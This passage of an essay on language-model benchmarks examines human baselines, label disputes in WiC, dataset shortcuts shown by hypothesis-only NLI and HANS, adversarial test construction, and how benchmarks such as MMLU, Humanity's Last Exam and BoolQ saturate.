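Random label errors lower the scores of both people and systems. Consistent labeling quirks lower people's scores more, because a fine-tuned system can learn them from the training examples as shortcuts. As evidence that systems did this, the critics point out that on some GLUE tasks, systems scored lower on the items where all five workers agreed than on the whole test set. In Nangia and Bowman's results, this was true of BERT only on WNLI and one of the two STS-B metrics. BERT's score on the full WNLI test set was no better than it would have got by always choosing the most common label, so its drop there is weak evidence that it had learned quirks in the data. The QQP results are stronger evidence for the critics' claim.

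### The WiC labels and the Copenhagen experiment

WiC has a more basic problem, because its labels depend on how dictionaries divide up meanings. Two uses of a word count as the same if they illustrate the same dictionary sense, usually one from WordNet, a large database of English words. The creators removed pairs with closely related senses, on which people scored 57%, barely better than guessing. But some fine distinctions remained, and the creators wrote that annotators would have scored substantially higher if they had seen the list of senses.

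*WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) shows how closely the labels follow the dictionary. Looking up the example sentences in WordNet reveals both senses for about half of the items, and guessing on the rest gives 76.1% accuracy on the test set. This is close to DeBERTa's 76.4%, though SuperGLUE's rules forbid such lookups. The human score of 80% is probably not peculiar to the four original annotators, since educated native speakers who labelled similar items in other languages for *XL-WiC* (2020) also scored around 80%.

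At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 participants to judge six WiC items. The majority contradicted the official label on three:

| Word | The two uses | Official label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | a dead telephone line; a dedicated line | same | 11 | 14 |
| fall | fall asleep; fall to pieces | same | 7 | 17 |
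| picture | a depressing picture of life in Poland; no clear picture of himself | different | 18 | 7 |

The experiment shows that some labels are debatable even among people with an interest in language, but six items are too few to show that half of WiC is wrong. The three debatable ones also appear in the critics' list of problematic examples, whereas the original annotators agreed with 80% of the labels on random samples. The task also cannot explain how systems passed the SuperGLUE baseline, because people were still ahead on WiC. Better labels might have raised the human score and delayed the date when systems passed the baseline, but they would have changed the systems' scores as well.

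Nangia and Bowman called the GLUE human baseline a conservative estimate in their paper's title and expected people to score higher with more training. Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models are superhuman, but they acknowledge that without fairer tests they cannot claim that people are still better.

### More recent human baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, addresses several of these problems. Under the standard, developers who include a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers who don't include one should explain why.

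*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends measuring human baselines on a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. It also recommends giving people and systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. GLUE would not have met this standard, because people saw 20 examples of a task while systems could train on hundreds of thousands.

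Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much human baselines can still differ. For *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand sound, 24 non-experts each answered 100 questions from a set of 640. The researchers scored the models on the same 640 questions, which avoids comparing scores from different test items. The human score for each question is the average over everyone who answered it, so it reflects a typical person's performance and isn't raised by taking a vote among the answers.

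*TasteVal* (2026) tests the ability to design and interpret AI experiments. Its baseline is much more demanding than GLUE's, which was the majority vote of five crowdworkers who were new to the task. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets, and the best attempt became the baseline.

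## Experiments with altered tests and the benchmarks that followed

A system may match even an accurate human baseline by relying on shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in a dataset that let it choose the right label without the ability the test was meant to measure. Researchers have looked for shortcuts by hiding part of each test item or by writing new items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

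### Entailment without the premise

A system for textual entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI), has to compare a hypothesis with a premise. Without the premise, it should rarely do better than always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested this by training a neural network on the hypotheses alone for each of ten datasets, including MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks. The table gives accuracy on five of them.

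| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best full system at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MNLI | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it even beat the best system that read both sentences. On MNLI it scored 20 points higher than guessing the most common label, while the best system that read both sentences scored 45 points higher.

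The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, for which crowdworkers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. Their word choices can reveal the label. "Not", for example, is common in hypotheses that contradict the premise. To find such words, Poliak and colleagues took the hypotheses containing each word and calculated what proportion had each label. A word that appeared in 100 hypotheses, 80 of them contradictions, would score 0.8 for "contradiction". But the way a dataset was built did not fully predict whether it had a usable shortcut. SPR and DPR both came from automatic conversions of older datasets, and only SPR had one.

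These results show that shortcuts were available, but not that the leading systems used them. Some correct guesses may also reflect real knowledge, since anyone who knows some biology can tell without reading a premise that "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is true.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether trained models had adopted three shortcuts. Its test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains many items on which the shortcuts fail.

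| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| The premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

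Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. In its training set, 2,158 examples fit the first shortcut and only 261 contradict it. HANS is much more balanced. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of its 30,000 items, which come from 30 sentence templates. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model cannot just pick the more plausible sentence.

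They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it nearly always answered "entailment", so its score was almost perfect when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but far below the 50% expected from guessing when it did not. It got every item that swaps subject and object wrong, including the one about the doctors and the lawyer. Three older models did about as badly or worse.

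Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76% compared with 92%, though three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers' errors did not show the pattern that the shortcuts produce, since their accuracy was about the same when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) as when it did not (77%).

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, making it about 8% larger. BERT now did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score barely changed, rising from 84.1% to 84.4%. Only the retrained version could reliably tell who visited whom, but the two versions would have looked almost identical on the GLUE leaderboard.

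The extra training did not always teach the general rule. In another experiment, the researchers left out the examples in which a passive sentence entails its active version but kept those in which it does not. BERT then got all examples of the omitted kind wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut, that passive sentences never entail anything.

### Do the failures apply to later models?

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment that added misleading text to SQuAD passages. The best system tested at the time fell from an F1 of 81 to 39 on the harder of two altered sets. XLNet, a 2019 model, fell from 89 to 69. That drop is still large, but XLNet's error rate on the altered set was about half that of the older system.

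Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. This matters because newer models could perform very differently. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, while DeBERTa got 96% right.

Systems also improved on SuperGLUE's diagnostic set of entailment pairs, which is scored as a Matthews correlation multiplied by 100. In 2019, Wang and colleagues reported 23 for BERT, 38 for BERT with extra training data, and 77 for people. Four of the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues listed in 2023 scored between 68 and 73. The fifth, Vega v2, scored −0.4, the same as a simple word-averaging program, so its team may not have submitted the model's real answers.

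HANS is therefore better evidence about GLUE than about SuperGLUE. MT-DNN, the first system to pass the GLUE baseline, was built on BERT and appeared only four months after HANS. The systems that passed the SuperGLUE baseline were much stronger. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

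### How SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen

The SuperGLUE team wanted tasks on which people still had a clear lead. It received about 30 proposals after a public call and tested both BERT and people on the most suitable ones. The table shows six tasks that the team dropped, with F1, accuracy or correlation on a scale of 100. The figure for Empathetic Reactions is the average of two scores.

| Dropped task | People | BERT |
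|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | 84.0 | 91.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Empathetic Reactions | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Query Well-Formedness | 88.4 | 82.3 |
| Ultrafine Entity Typing | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| GAP (pronouns) | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| Average | 72.4 | 72.9 |

People led the basic version of BERT by 20.8 points on the eight tasks that Wang and colleagues kept. Including these six as well would have reduced the lead to about 12 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers found it hard to train workers on some of the dropped tasks.

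Choosing tasks by BERT's scores also favoured tasks on which BERT had a specific weakness. The WSC pronoun puzzles alone accounted for about 4.5 points of the gap. Wang and colleagues thought BERT did badly on these puzzles because the training set was small and they had not added examples to it. A gap like this can close quickly without an equally large improvement in language understanding.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

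In Adversarial NLI (2020) and Dynabench (2021), crowdworkers see a model's answers as they write and try to produce items that it gets wrong. When a better model arrives, they can write new items against it, so the test can change as systems improve. Dynabench uses this method for entailment, question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

Bowman objects that absolute scores on such tests do not show how capable a model is. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary items right, and a test consists only of items it gets wrong. The model scores zero on that test. An equally good model that makes unrelated mistakes scores 90%, while a model that closely resembles the first scores near zero, however good both are.

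The same method could make people look incompetent. Careful readers disagree about the right label on many entailment items, and a reader would score zero on a test made up only of items where that reader disagreed with the majority.

Bowman objects to treating the scores as a measure of ability. He considers the usefulness of these tests for comparing models a largely separate question. Researchers have often ignored the distinction. One paper cited Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models do not take account of negation, without mentioning that workers had written the items to make models fail.

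Declerck and colleagues find the approach appealing but warn that workers may focus on a few weaknesses or on rare kinds of sentence. They also note, in 2023, that most Dynabench tasks had no human score, so it is impossible to tell when a system has outperformed people.

### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020) changed the subject matter instead. It consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and researchers usually give them to general-purpose models without fine-tuning, so the models have less opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks from thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning had made a large difference on the older tests. In early 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA and 64.6 on WiC without fine-tuning, while the leading fine-tuned systems scored at least 97 and 77.

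MMLU no longer separates the best models well. *The AI Benchmark That Stumps Every Model* (2026) describes leading systems' scores on it as near-perfect. The article is about Humanity's Last Exam, a harder replacement with 2,500 questions written by experts.

Humanity's Last Exam was built by trying every question on leading AI models and rejecting any that a model answered correctly. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the test came out in early 2025. Bowman's objection applies here too, because the low scores resulted partly from this selection and so do not show what share of expert-level questions those models could answer. By February 2026 the best models still scored below 50%.

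### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, a Google team took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), writing questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. It covers visual perception as well as skills such as arithmetic, common sense and following instructions.

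Its main innovation is to score consistency. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes will get all four of four attempts right only 89% of the time. But someone who wants to automate a task needs to know how often a model will fail over many attempts, which is easy to overlook with a single-attempt score.

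Scoring models on consistency also separates the best ones more clearly. The top five were within about two points of each other on single attempts but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. Errors in visual perception, which GLUE and SuperGLUE do not test, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models got wrong, though less strictly than Humanity's Last Exam did. They tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The results therefore probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

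People's lead on easy questions can also disappear. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine participants. Its creators once stated on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including one that scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim.

### Which benchmarks stay useful?

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that keep a benchmark useful for longer. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high. The index is exp(−R²), where:

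R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores as proportions, and m defaults to the square root of the number of test items. The table compares this default with setting m to the full 3,245 questions for BoolQ. The five leading SuperGLUE systems that Declerck and colleagues listed scored between 90.5 and 92.4 on BoolQ.

| | Square root (default) | Full number |
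|---|---|---|
| m | 57 | 3,245 |
| Standard error of the gap | 5.2 points | 0.7 points |
| R | 0.36 | 2.74 |
| Saturation index | 0.88 | 0.0006 |
| Band | high | very low |

The 1.9-point gap corresponds to about 62 questions, which is large compared with the sampling error when the full number of items is used. But with the default setting, BoolQ looks highly saturated, and the index would fall below 0.7 only if the gap exceeded about three points, or 100 questions.

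Using the full number would create the opposite problem, because the benchmark would appear to distinguish systems that are equally good. The scores of five such systems would still differ by chance. If their errors were independent, R would typically be about 1.6, which gives an index of only 0.07.

The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends heavily on the default setting and is not a reliable estimate of how many benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models.

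The index also does not measure whether scores are close to the maximum. LiveBench, whose creators update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data, has an index of 0.99, although the best models score only about 79%. By the paper's definition, this looks more like stagnation than saturation. Humanity's Last Exam has an index of 0.22, so it still separated the top models well.

Age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of the index. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores. The effect of age was modest. Saturation rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar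 age. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that keeping test data private prevents saturation, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large benefit. For example, if two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would be about 7% to 93%.
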